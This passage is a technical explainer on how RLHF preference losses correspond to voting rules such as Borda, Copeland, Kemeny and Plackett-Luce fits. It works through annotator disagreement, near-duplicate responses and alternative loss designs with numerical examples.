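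Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell then applied it to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). They studied hidden context, which is information that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. If annotators differ and the reward model receives only prompts and responses, the data average over the annotators, and the rewards follow the Borda count of that average.

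One example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a form of US aid for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This benefits the majority slightly but does great harm to the students who needed the grant. If 80% of customers are well off and always prefer the other content, and the other 20% always prefer the grant information, then the grant information wins 20% of its comparisons, whether the poorer students find it mildly useful or could not afford college without it.

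Hidden context can differ between comparisons even when the same person rates them. In one widely used dataset from Anthropic, raters chose the more helpful and honest response in some comparisons and the response that avoided going along with a harmful request in others. The reward model's input doesn't include which instruction the rater was following. In effect, the two instructions are two blocs of voters, and the developer sets the size of each bloc by deciding how many comparisons to collect under each instruction. Siththaranjan and colleagues also count momentary errors and moods as hidden context, so their account includes the usual view of annotators as noisy as a special case.

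They propose estimating a distribution of possible rewards for each response instead of a single number. A wide distribution suggests that hidden context matters for that response. On the Anthropic data, this method detected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness without labels showing which instruction each comparison came from. When the researchers penalized responses with uncertain rewards, the reward model became much less likely to prefer the responses that jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) produce.

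### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes the shares $p_{ij}$ are known, which in practice requires very many comparisons of each pair. In the running example, B leads C by one point, so one annotator switching from BCA to CBA would reverse their order. Real datasets rarely contain many judgements of the same two responses, so sampling error alone can change which of two close responses gets the higher reward.

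The loss must also have a minimum. If every annotator prefers B to everything else, the loss keeps falling as B's reward rises, so the reward grows without limit. Newman's exact requirement is that a chain of wins lead from every competitor to every other. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead keep the rewards finite by adding a small penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i r_i^2$, to the loss. The penalty does not change the order of the rewards, because it only adds an increasing term, proportional to $\lambda t$, to the function $f(t)$.

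To guarantee the Borda order, each response's reward must also be able to change independently of the others. A neural network computes all its rewards from the same parameters, so the order is not guaranteed.

Finally, the comparisons have to come from one fixed distribution. They don't have to be uniform. In the version that Halpern and colleagues prove, both responses in a comparison come from the same distribution $D$, and the Borda score of a response $y$ is its chance of beating a random draw from it:

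$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim D}\big[P(y \succ y')\big].$$

If some pairs get extra comparisons for other reasons, the result can fail. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), which uses the theorem to study leaderboards that rank AI models by votes, makes the same point about uneven match-ups. In the running example, suppose the developer collects extra comparisons between B and C, perhaps to separate the two leading responses. Those comparisons go 13–12 in C's favour. If B and C are compared twice as often as each of the other pairs, they get equal rewards. With any more comparisons than that, C gets the highest reward, even though no annotator has changed their mind.

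### How a majority's favourite can lose

With the Borda score, a response's reward depends on which other responses the developer happened to compare it with, and some of these may be near-duplicates.

Suppose three annotators rank X, Y, Y′ and two rank Y, Y′, X, where Y′ is a slightly worse copy of Y. Without Y′, X beats Y 3–2 and gets the higher reward. With Y′ present, a response earns one point each time an annotator ranks it above another response. X earns 6 points, two from each of its three supporters. Y earns 7, one from each of those three annotators and two from each of the others, and Y′ earns 2. The fitted reward for Y is about 0.31 higher than for X, even though three of the five annotators still rank X first. A rule that always elects the Condorcet winner would choose X.

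*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the same five rankings with colours as the options. Three people like blue best, then red, then green, and two like red best, then green, then blue. The paper argues that an alignment method should return the majority's favourite, blue, and that adding green should not affect the choice between blue and red.

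A defender of Borda can reply that green's position is evidence of how strongly people feel about red and blue. The people who like blue best put red second, while the people who like red best put blue last. Perhaps the first group would be content with red and the second would be unhappy with blue, in which case red is a sensible compromise. This inference is reasonable if green is a real alternative, but not if the third option is a copy. Y′ sits between Y and X on two of the lists because it is almost the same text as Y, so its position there is not evidence of how strongly those two annotators dislike X. The Borda count treats the two cases identically because the rankings are identical.

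The problem gets worse with more copies. Suppose that there are $N_X$ responses of one kind and $N_Y$ of another. A share $p$ of annotators prefer every response of the X kind to every response of the Y kind, the rest prefer the reverse, and everyone agrees on the order within each kind. The average number of rivals beaten is then

$$\text{best X: } (N_X - 1) + p N_Y, \qquad \text{best Y: } (N_Y - 1) + (1-p) N_X.$$

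The best Y gets the higher reward whenever $N_Y/(N_X + N_Y)$ is greater than $p$. Y wins in the five-annotator case because two of the three responses are of the Y kind and only 60% of annotators prefer X. If 80% of the responses are of the Y kind, X loses if fewer than 80% of annotators prefer it.

Having many versions of an answer hurts it under plurality, because they split the first-choice votes, but helps the best version under Borda, because it can easily beat the others and earns points each time it does.

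Such copies are likely because developers usually sample the responses from a language model. Halpern and colleagues explain that a model concentrates its probability on a few meanings and styles for each prompt. The same answer then appears in many forms, for example with its explanation reordered or a few words added. The number of forms in the data depends largely on sampling and filtering, which have little to do with what annotators want. About 80% of the metaphors about time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected involved a river. If annotators agreed on which river metaphors were better written, a metaphor without a river could rank below the best river metaphor even if 75% of annotators preferred it to any river metaphor.

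If annotators cannot tell the copies apart and choose between them at random, this advantage disappears, and the majority's kind of response keeps its lead. But copies can still change the winner when there are three kinds of response. Procaccia and colleagues prove this with an example in which groups making up 40%, 30% and 30% of annotators rank three responses abc, cab and bca, with some noise in their choices. Response a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% of the time, and c beats a 55% of the time, which gives a the highest Borda score. Adding an exact copy of c gives every response another contest against c, which b usually wins and a usually loses, so b overtakes a.

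Their test with descriptions of Paris has the same structure, with romance, art and food as the three topics. The near-duplicates were descriptions focused on restaurants, which are close to food. The simulated annotators tended to prefer art to food and food to romance, which explains why the highest reward moved from romance to art.

### Giving duplicates less weight

Procaccia and colleagues designed their weights for near-duplicates with this pairwise loss in mind. Their goal is robustness to approximate clones, which means that for every tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that when a response is added within ε of an existing one, the two get rewards within δ of each other and no existing reward changes by more than δ. This is stricter than the traditional requirement in voting theory, which concerns only who wins. The definition applies when the observed win shares match the true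 ones, because with little data even an exact copy can bring new information about annotators' preferences.

The ordinary loss fails this test. In the revised loss, $w_i$ is the share of the space that lies closest to response $i$, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of the two responses' weights:

$$L_w(r) = -\sum_{i \neq j} w_i w_j\, p_{ij} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i w_i r_i^2.$$

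They illustrate the weights with responses at three corners of a square with sides of length 1. The response at the middle corner gets a weight of 0.25, and the other two get 0.375 each. If a near-duplicate is added 0.1 away from one of those two, the original's weight falls to 0.025 and the near-duplicate gets 0.395. This very uneven split makes little difference because the two responses have almost the same win shares against everything else. Their combined weight is 0.42, fairly close to the earlier 0.375, and the weights of the other two responses fall only slightly.

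The earlier proof also works for this loss if the sums are weighted. The rewards now follow each response's weighted win share, $\sum_j w_j p_{ij}$, where a response counts as tying with itself. In the Paris example, copying the food response no longer helps the art response, because the two food responses together have roughly the weight that the original had alone.

The five-annotator case is harder. Suppose that X has a weight of 1/2 and that Y and Y′ have 1/4 each. The weighted win shares of X and Y are

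$$\text{X: } \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.6 = 0.55, \qquad \text{Y: } \tfrac12 \cdot 0.4 + \tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 \cdot 1 = 0.575.$$

Y still wins. This does not contradict the theorem, because the example doesn't meet its smoothness assumption. Under that assumption, people choose almost at random between two nearly identical texts, but here all five annotators prefer Y to Y′. A wrong date in Y′ could explain their agreement, since it would barely change the text's position in the space but any careful annotator would mark it down.

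The weights do help. If annotators preferred Y to Y′ only 85% of the time, X would win with the weights and lose without them. If at least 75% of annotators preferred X, it would win against any number of inferior copies that shared the other half of the weight equally. Without the weights, enough copies can defeat X unless every annotator prefers it.

The method also has drawbacks. A developer has to choose an embedding, a measure of distance and the boundaries of the space. Halpern and colleagues note that instead of detecting duplicates, the developer now has to specify when responses count as close. For the Paris test, Procaccia and colleagues used a cube in the embedding space, and other choices gave similar results. But most points in such a cube probably don't correspond to any sensible answer. A response at the edge of a large empty region gets a large weight, even if the region is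 empty because nobody would write anything there.

The theory assumes many comparisons per pair, but the Paris test didn't have that many. It used a neural network and 1,000 comparisons per dataset. Procaccia and colleagues caution that the test is a single constructed example, so it can't show how often near-duplicates cause trouble in practice.

They also interpret the weighted loss as an approximation to the loss a developer would get by comparing every possible response in the embedding space. Each response is then compared with others spread evenly over that space, whereas the ordinary loss compares it with whatever the language model tends to write. Annotators choose neither set, and the Borda winner can depend on which one the developer uses.

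## The case for fitting the whole ranking

An annotator who ranks three responses A > B > C makes one judgement, but the all-pairs objective counts it as three, even though A over C follows from the other two. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) explains that pairwise methods use a composite likelihood, which multiplies the probabilities of overlapping pieces of the data. The full-ranking objective uses the joint likelihood of the whole ranking.

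Treating the pairs as independent gives some probability to outcomes that no ranking can produce. Suppose the exponentiated rewards of A, B and C are 3, 2 and 1. If each pair were a separate Bradley-Terry contest, A would beat B with probability 3/5, B would beat C with probability 2/3, and C would beat A with probability 1/4. These three results form a cycle, which would occur with probability 1/10, as would the opposite cycle. So a fifth of the probability goes to cycles, although one annotator's ranking can't contain any. The Plackett-Luce model gives all the probability to the six possible orders.

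The full-ranking loss also has fewer terms than the all-pairs loss, 8 instead of 36 for nine responses, and it still uses every position in the ranking. If the Plackett-Luce model is correct, the full-ranking loss estimates the rewards at least as accurately as the all-pairs loss, given enough data.

### Choosing from a shrinking list

Because the Plackett-Luce model builds a ranking of K responses by repeated choice, the loss is a sum of K−1 best-versus-rest losses on shorter and shorter lists. *C2-DPO* (2025) writes this sum as a series of classification problems in which the correct answer is the highest-ranked response left on the list.

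Rafailov and colleagues derived the version that trains the policy directly:

$$L_{\text{full}}(\pi) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{\big(\pi(y_k \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid x)\big)^{\beta}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} \big(\pi(y_j \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x)\big)^{\beta}}.$$

The term that depends only on the prompt cancels at each stage, as it does for pairs.

### How much credit each place earns

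Training raises or lowers a response's reward according to the derivative of the ranking's log probability. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) gives the formula. Let $p_i^{(k)}$ be the model's probability that the annotator picks response $i$ at stage $k$, given the responses still on the list, and let it be zero once $i$ is gone. The credit that response $i$ gets from one ranking is

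$$\text{credit}_i = \mathbf{1}\{i \text{ is not last}\} - \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} p_i^{(k)}.$$

The credits from one ranking add up to zero, so whatever one response gains, the others lose.

When training starts and all the rewards are equal, a response's score under the full-ranking loss depends only on its place in the ranking. With three responses, first place gets 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, second place gets 1 − 1/3 − 1/2 = 1/6, and last place gets −1/3 − 1/2 = −5/6. Adding 5/6 to each and doubling gives 3, 2 and 0 points. The gap between second and last is therefore larger than the gap between first and second, whereas the Borda count spaces them evenly at 2, 1 and 0.

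Once the rewards differ, a response can receive different amounts of credit for the same place, depending on which responses it beats. Suppose the exponentiated rewards, which statisticians call strengths, are 0.244 for A, 0.376 for B and 0.380 for C. B is second in both ABC and CBA. In ABC, B has a 50% chance of beating C once A is removed, and its credit is about 0.13. In CBA, B has a 61% chance of beating A once C is removed, and its credit is about 0.02. B receives more credit in ABC because C is stronger than A, so B was less likely to beat it.

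At the best fit, each response's credits add up to zero over all the annotators. This gives one condition per response:

$$\sum_{\text{annotators}} \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} p_i^{(k)} = \text{number of annotators who do not rank } i \text{ last}.$$

The full-ranking condition resembles the all-pairs condition, except that its predicted side depends on the rankings as well as the rewards, because the rankings determine which rivals remain at each stage. *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Han and Xu, 2023) points out this difference and describes the all-pairs fit as matching each response's average rank to its expected rank under the model.

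Fitting Plackett-Luce to many annotators' rankings gives a collective order, whether or not the annotators are noisy observers of one truth. Conitzer (2012) notes in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* that a maximum likelihood estimate computed from votes is itself a voting rule. The Plackett-Luce fit is not among the rules described so far.

### Fitting the 25 annotators

In the running example, 12 annotators don't rank A last, 18 don't rank B last, and 20 don't rank C last. Ten rank A first, nine B and six C, which determines how often each pair remains for the second choice. With strengths $a$, $b$ and $c$ that add up to 1, the conditions are

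$$25a + \frac{9a}{a+c} + \frac{6a}{a+b} = 12, \qquad 25b + \frac{10b}{b+c} + \frac{6b}{a+b} = 18, \qquad 25c + \frac{10c}{b+c} + \frac{9c}{a+c} = 20.$$

The solution is about 0.244 for A, 0.376 for B and 0.380 for C. The full-ranking loss therefore gives the highest reward to C, the Condorcet winner, whereas the best-versus-rest loss gives it to A and the all-pairs loss gives it to B. C's reward is only about 0.011 higher than B's. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a policy trained to the exact optimum would multiply C's odds against B by about 1.7.

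C wins because it has the fewest last places, and its lead depends on how strong A is. Suppose that B and C had equal strengths, and let $q$ be the chance that either would beat A in a two-way choice. Subtracting B's condition from C's shows that C should get the higher reward if

$$20 + 6q > 18 + 9q, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q < \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

So between B and C, a first place is worth $1 + q$ points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. If A is very weak, $q$ is close to 1 and the points match the Borda count, which B wins. If A is very strong, $q$ is close to 0 and only last places matter. Here $q$ is about 0.61, which is just low enough for C to win.

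Adding ten annotators who are evenly split between B and C can reverse the result. Suppose five of them report BCA and five report CBA. B and C gain the same number of first and second places, so the gap between them stays the same under any positional scoring rule. C is still the Condorcet winner, by 18–17 against B and 23–12 against A. But the new rankings all put A last, which raises $q$ to about 0.73, and B now gets the highest reward. The full-ranking loss agreed with the Condorcet winner in the original example only because of how A happened to do against B and C.

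The failure is larger in the five-annotator case from the previous section, where three annotators rank the responses X, Y, Y′ and two rank them Y, Y′, X. The fitted strengths are about 0.53 for Y, 0.32 for X and 0.15 for Y′. Three of the five annotators rank X first, yet Y's reward is 0.49 higher. The all-pairs loss also wrongly put Y above X, but only by 0.31. The gap is larger with this fit because two annotators rank X last, while nobody ranks Y last.

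### Luce's assumption and near-duplicates

Like the best-versus-rest loss, the Plackett-Luce model assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which the psychologist Duncan Luce introduced in 1959. In symbols, if $P(i \mid S)$ is the chance that an annotator picks response $i$ from the slate $S$, then for any two slates $S$ and $T$ that both contain $i$ and $j$,

$$\frac{P(i \mid S)}{P(j \mid S)} = \frac{P(i \mid T)}{P(j \mid T)}.$$

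This assumption allows one number per response to predict choices from any slate. Han and Xu show that Plackett-Luce follows from it and one other assumption, that each choice depends only on the responses still on the list. What an annotator picks first must therefore not help predict the second choice.

The same model can also be derived by assuming that each annotator's reward for a response is a shared base reward plus a random amount, drawn independently for each response from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with recipes, where the base reward is how appealing a dish generally is and the random amount is one person's taste. A person's tastes for a curry and a salad could plausibly be independent, but their tastes for two versions of the same curry are not, because somebody who loves one will love the other.

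The earlier vote-splitting example shows how much this matters. Of 100 annotators, 60 prefer X to Y and 40 prefer Y to X. X′ is a copy of X, and half of each group ranks it above X. The fitted strengths are exactly 0.4 for X, 0.4 for X′ and 0.2 for Y, whereas the best-versus-rest loss gave Y the highest reward. The full-ranking loss avoids this failure because it also uses second choices, and all 60 annotators who rank one version of X first rank the other second.

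But it overcorrects, because adding the copy increases X's lead over Y from 0.41 to 0.69 (log 2) although nobody has changed their mind. The loss therefore fails Procaccia and colleagues' standard that adding an exact copy should not change the existing rewards. The all-pairs loss meets this standard here because the 60–40 and 50–50 splits fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly.

The overcorrection can make an unpopular answer win. Suppose the slate contains one Y and several interchangeable versions of X. The table shows the share of annotators who must prefer X before its versions get a higher reward than Y.

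| Versions of X | Best-versus-rest | All-pairs | Full-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 50% | 44% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% | 41% |
| 8 | 89% | 50% | 33% |

When a slate of nine responses contains eight versions of X and one of Y, the full-ranking loss favours X even if nearly two-thirds of annotators prefer Y. Everyone who prefers X ranks Y last, and last place lowers Y's score about twice as much as first place raises it. A developer who samples slates from a language model that repeats itself would therefore tend to reinforce the responses it already repeats, whereas training on only the first choices from the same slates would tend to discourage them.

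### Responses that divide people

Responses that divide annotators can break the assumptions too, as near-duplicates do. In the running example, 10 annotators rank A first, 13 rank it last, and only 2 rank it second. The fitted model predicts about 6 first places, 7 second places and 11 or 12 last places. It can represent A as a weak response, but not as one that most annotators rank either first or last. It also predicts that nearly four annotators would report the ranking CAB, but none did.

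Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, traces this limitation to the Cox proportional hazards model from medical statistics, which estimates how patients' characteristics affect the time until an event such as death. The Plackett-Luce likelihood has the same form as the one used to fit the Cox model, with an annotator's utility in place of time. The model therefore requires that one of any two responses be more likely than the other to exceed any given level of utility, from barely acceptable to excellent. A polarizing response can be more likely than its rival to delight people and also more likely to annoy them, so no single reward describes it correctly. Nagpal expects this to distort preferences on polarizing topics, but doesn't measure by how much. Bradley-Terry has the same restriction, so splitting the rankings into pairs doesn't remove it.

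A more direct remedy is to fit several Plackett-Luce models at once. *MoPLEx* (2026) does this with expectation-maximization, an algorithm that alternates between estimating which component of the mixture each ranking probably came from and refitting the components to those estimates. With components $g$ that have shares $\alpha_g$ and their own rewards, the probability of a ranking $\tau$ becomes

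$$P(\tau) = \sum_g \alpha_g\, P_g(\tau).$$

This can describe one group that loves A and another that hates it. It also gives the developer several rewards for the same response, so somebody still has to decide how to combine them.

### Stopping after the top few

Fitting the whole ranking assumes that annotators take the sixth choice as seriously as the first. A top-k likelihood drops that assumption by stopping after k choices:

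$$L_{\text{top-}k} = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r_j}}.$$

Responses ranked below the top k still count as losers, but their order has no effect. With k = 1 this is the best-versus-rest loss, and with k = K−1 it is the full-ranking loss. Tang and Feng include a direct-policy version in Ranked Choice Preference Optimization, a framework that can turn various models of choice into training losses. They suggest that picking the top few responses is fairly easy, while ordering the rest burdens annotators and adds noise. In their experiments, using the top two of five responses generally worked better than using the top three or four.

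Stopping early also changes the voting rule. The table shows the credit each place earns on a slate of five while all rewards are still equal, rescaled so that first place earns 1 and last earns 0.

| Loss | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-versus-rest | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 3 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| Full-ranking | 1 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0 |
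| All-pairs | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

The top-2 loss is close to letting each annotator approve two responses, with a small bonus for the favourite. The full-ranking loss has its largest drop between fourth and fifth place, so an annotator who orders the bottom of the list carelessly can considerably distort the training signal.

The same approach can handle ties, which InstructGPT's training skipped. If an annotator puts A first and can't separate B and C, the probability of that ranking is the sum of the probabilities of ABC and ACB. *Mult-DPO* (2026), a method for recommender systems, sums Plackett-Luce likelihoods in this way, then replaces the sum with a simpler approximation. It also extends the method to language-model data with several levels of preference.

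### Using the order without the spacing

Tang and Feng's other main loss replaces Plackett-Luce with a Mallows-type model. Such models assume one central ranking and make other rankings less likely the further they are from it. In their version, the chance of picking response $y$ from a slate of K depends only on $d$, the number of responses on the slate that the central ranking places above it:

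$$P(y \mid S) = \frac{\phi^{d}}{1 + \phi + \dots + \phi^{K-1}}, \qquad 0 < \phi < 1.$$

If φ is 0.5, the better of two responses wins two-thirds of the time, whether it is slightly better or far better. The corresponding top-k loss is

$$-\log \phi(x) \left[ \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} (K-i)\, \sigma(r_{i+1} - r_i) + \sum_{j=k+1}^{K} \sigma(r_j - r_k) \right].$$

The exact model would count each pair in the wrong order as one error, multiplied by the pair's weight. Each pair's error is then a step function, which has no useful slope for training, so Tang and Feng replace each step with the smooth function σ.

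This limits the damage from odd rankings. Under Plackett-Luce, the loss from a ranking that contradicts the rewards grows without limit as the rewards move apart. Here, a pair in the wrong order never adds more than its weight to the loss, and higher places have larger weights. The factor −log φ(x) also gives more weight to prompts on which preferences are more consistent. Tang and Feng estimate φ(x) from the language model's uncertainty about its next words. This is convenient, but that uncertainty can be low even for a question on which people disagree.

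This loss is less reassuring as a way of combining votes. With k = 1 and one shared slate, the exact model orders the responses by their number of first places, as plurality does. With k = 2 in the running example, each ranking contributes twice the penalty for its first and second responses, plus the penalty for its second and third, but nothing for its first and third. The six annotators who report CBA therefore add no direct penalty for placing C below A, although they prefer C to A. Of the six possible orders, B first, A second and C last has the lowest total weighted penalty, 32. The smooth loss approaches the same minimum as the rewards move further apart in that order, so C, the Condorcet winner, gets the lowest reward.

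### Allowing for wrong labels

A third variant keeps Plackett-Luce but assumes that some of the reported rankings may be wrong. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, consider annotators who are inconsistent, responses that are nearly tied, and reward models that produce noisy rankings. They let an imaginary adversary move a share ρ of the probability from the observed ranking to any others, and train against the worst case:

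$$L_{\text{robust}} = (1-\rho)\, L_{\text{full}}(\text{observed ranking}) + \rho \max_{\tau} L_{\text{full}}(\tau).$$

Wu and colleagues prove that the worst ranking always orders the responses from lowest to highest current reward, so sorting them finds it without checking all K! orders (362,880 for a slate of nine). The added term penalizes any gap between rewards, which keeps the model from becoming too confident because of a few bad labels.

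The correction can also remove a small lead. In the running example, setting ρ to just 0.01 gives B and C exactly the same reward. Whichever of the two is ahead, the worst-case ranking puts the other first, and this penalty outweighs the slight evidence for C. Treating them as tied is reasonable if the labels contain errors, since one changed ranking could reverse either of C's 13–12 victories. But if all 25 annotators meant what they reported, the correction discards a real majority, and the developer needs some other reason to choose between B and C.

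## The case for choosing the voting rule first

In the running example, A, B and C each win under one of the three standard losses, but nobody designed those losses with annotator disagreement in mind. A developer could instead first decide how the annotators' preferences should count, and then build a loss to match. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe alignment as choosing a voting rule for its properties, then training the model so that its responses come as close as possible to what the rule returns.

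*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews work on learned voting rules and auctions. An and Du suggest using the axioms of voting theory, the properties a rule should have, both to specify a loss and to audit the trained system.

Choosing a voting rule leaves open who gets to vote. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors still combines preferences by some rule, but they are not society's preferences.

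### Points as training targets

A small change to the best-versus-rest loss is enough to produce any positional scoring rule. That loss gives the first-ranked response a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0. Suppose the developer uses the rule's points as weights instead, with $s_k$ points for place $k$:

$$L_s = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k \log \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r_j}}.$$

Let $S_i$ be the total points that response $i$ earns from all the annotators, who again see the same slate. Added up over the annotators, the loss is

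$$-\sum_i S_i r_i + \Big(\sum_i S_i\Big) \log \sum_j e^{r_j}.$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}} = \frac{S_i}{\sum_j S_j}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad r_i = \log S_i + \text{constant}.$$

The rewards therefore rank the responses by total points. The points can't be negative, because a response with a negative total would let the loss fall without limit. If a rule assigns negative points, the developer can remove them by adding the same number to the points for every place. This keeps the order of the responses but moves their rewards closer together.

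With three responses, the developer only has to decide how much a second place is worth. If first place earns 1 point, second place $t$ and last place 0, then in the running example A has $10 + 2t$ points, B has $9 + 9t$ and C has $6 + 14t$. A wins if $t$ is below 1/7, B wins if it is between 1/7 and 3/5, and C wins if it is above 3/5. The developer can discuss the value of $t$ with people who know nothing about loss functions.

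The method also works if only one annotator ranks each slate, because the loss adds up points from separate rankings. With random slates, the rewards follow the average points a response receives when it appears in a slate, by the same argument as for first choices.

No value of $t$ always gives the highest reward to the Condorcet winner, though. In the running example, the Condorcet winner is C, which gets the highest reward only if $t$ is above 3/5. X is the Condorcet winner in the earlier case where three annotators rank X, Y, Y′ and two rank Y, Y′, X. It gets 3 points and Y gets $2 + 3t$, so X comes first only if $t$ is below 1/3. A developer who wants the Condorcet winner to get the highest reward in both cases can't use a points rule.

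### Training on the majority's verdict

The simplest alternative is to settle each comparison by majority vote before training. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, write the resulting loss as

$$L_{\text{maj}} = -\sum_{i \neq j} \mathbf{1}\big[p_{ij} > \tfrac12\big] \log \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where $p_{ij}$ is again the share of annotators who prefer response $i$ to response $j$. This is the all-pairs loss with every share rounded to 0 or 1. The rewards therefore follow the number of head-to-head contests that each response wins, which is the Copeland rule. In the running example C wins two contests, B one and A none, so C gets the highest reward.

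Xiao and colleagues prove that with complete rankings, this loss always ranks a Condorcet winner first. It also gives one response a higher reward than another if every annotator prefers it, a property called unanimity or, in economics, Pareto optimality. According to Halpern and colleagues, the developers of many prominent systems already reduce their labels to majority votes and treat disagreement between annotators as noise. In doing so, they have adopted the Copeland rule, perhaps without intending to.

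The proof must be repaired by adding the small penalty that Siththaranjan and colleagues used. A Condorcet winner now wins every comparison unanimously, so the loss has no finite minimum without the penalty.

A larger drawback is that the loss treats C's 13–12 victories the same as unanimous ones. It also requires several labels for each pair, because a single label can't show which response most labelers prefer.

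### Losses that count disagreements

*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes losses that work on individual labels, without first collecting the votes for each pair. One of them targets the Kemeny rule, which chooses the collective order that agrees with as many of the annotators' pairwise preferences as possible. In the running example, this order is C, B, A, which agrees with 41 of the 75 preferences, compared with 40 for B, C, A.

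Like Tang and Feng's Mallows-type loss, the Soft Kemeny loss replaces the count of errors with a smooth function that limits the cost of any one error:

$$L_{\text{Kem}} = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{y\,\Delta}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the reward of the first response minus that of the second, $y$ is 1 if the annotator prefers the first and −1 otherwise, and $\tau$ controls the smoothing. An and colleagues prove that as $\tau$ goes to zero, any limit of the loss's minimizers gives an order with the fewest disagreements among the orders the reward model can represent.

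The theorem applies only to the minimum of the loss, not to the path training takes to reach it. When all the rewards are equal, the gradient of this loss is proportional to each response's Borda total minus the average total. In the running example, gradient descent therefore puts B ahead first, and C overtakes B only after A has fallen well behind. A developer who chose the Kemeny rule and stopped training early could get the Borda winner.

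Their other new loss is meant for the Copeland rule:

$$L_{\text{Cop}} = -y \tanh\!\Big[\kappa\big(\sigma(\Delta/\tau) - \tfrac12\big)\Big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta^2.$$

The first term levels off, so once a response is clearly ahead, a bigger lead adds almost nothing. The second term keeps the rewards finite. The guarantee is weaker here. An and colleagues prove that for a single pair, the best reward difference favours the majority's choice, and that for any fixed set of rewards, a smoothed count of wins and losses approaches the exact count. Neither result shows that fitting all the pairs together produces the Copeland order.

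In fact it need not. Without the smoothing and the penalty, the joint loss is proportional to

$$-\sum_{i<j} (2p_{ij} - 1)\,\operatorname{sign}(r_i - r_j),$$

which is the Kemeny criterion again, because each contest counts in proportion to its margin. With a very strong penalty, the rewards follow the Borda count instead. The Kemeny and Copeland rules both rank a Condorcet winner first, so the difference matters only if there isn't one.

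The experiments used artificial preferences over five, seven or nine alternatives, each with its own freely adjustable reward. Soft Kemeny came much closer to the Kemeny order than the Bradley-Terry loss did. In mixtures of groups with different preferences, Soft Kemeny always chose the Condorcet winner, and Soft Copeland did so when the majorities were stable. The experiments tested the mathematics without a language model, so they provide little evidence about how the methods perform in practice.

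### When standard training already follows the majority

Xiao and colleagues also defend the ordinary all-pairs loss. They ask why RLHF works well if it fails so many of voting theory's requirements, and answer that developers usually pay for only one label per comparison. They assume that exactly one labeler judges each pair of responses, though different people can judge different pairs and the labels may form cycles.

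Every observed share $p_{ij}$ is then 0 or 1, so the ordinary loss and the majority-verdict loss are the same. Under this assumption, they prove that standard training satisfies two conditions:

- Condorcet consistency: if a Condorcet winner exists, it gets the highest reward.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority preferences form a consistent order, the rewards follow it.

The theorem is correct, apart from the same need for a penalty, but its "majority" for each pair is a single annotator. Suppose a different randomly chosen annotator from the running example judges each of the three pairs. A majority of all 25 annotators prefers C to each rival, but C wins both of its comparisons only 27% of the time (0.52 × 0.52). B wins both of its comparisons 29% of the time, and A wins both of its comparisons 19% of the time. The remaining 25% of the time, the three labels form a cycle.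 Standard training would recover the winner of these labels, which would be B slightly more often than C.

The assumption also doesn't fit InstructGPT well, because its labelers ranked whole slates of responses. If one annotator ranks A, B and C, the "Condorcet winner" in the data is that annotator's favorite, which is A 40% of the time. A reward model that generalizes across similar prompts presumably averages many such labels, which would recover the population's preference shares and therefore the Borda count.

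Xiao and colleagues say the agreement with majority rule is largely incidental and results from saving money on labels. They recommend the majority-verdict loss for developers who collect several labels per pair, and say its main limitation is the cost of collecting those labels.

Collecting judgments may cost less if the voters are not people. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat written principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as voters. A language model could plausibly apply each of a handful of principles to every pair of responses. But Hollender and Kraiczy also prove that reward models of limited capacity can violate even unanimous preferences.

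### Choosing a lottery

Majority rule has no obvious winner when the majorities form a cycle. Suppose 20 annotators rank three other responses, D, E and F. Nine report DEF, six report EFD and five report FDE. D beats E 14–6, E beats F 15–5, and F beats D 11–9. The Copeland rule produces a three-way tie. The Kemeny rule overrides the narrowest majority, F over D, and produces the ranking DEF. The Borda count also puts D first, with 23 points to 21 for E and 16 for F.

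Maura-Rivero and colleagues prefer a voting rule that returns a probability distribution over responses instead of a single winner, since a language model produces such a distribution anyway. They recommend the maximal lottery, which Germain Kreweras introduced in 1965 and Peter Fishburn later developed.

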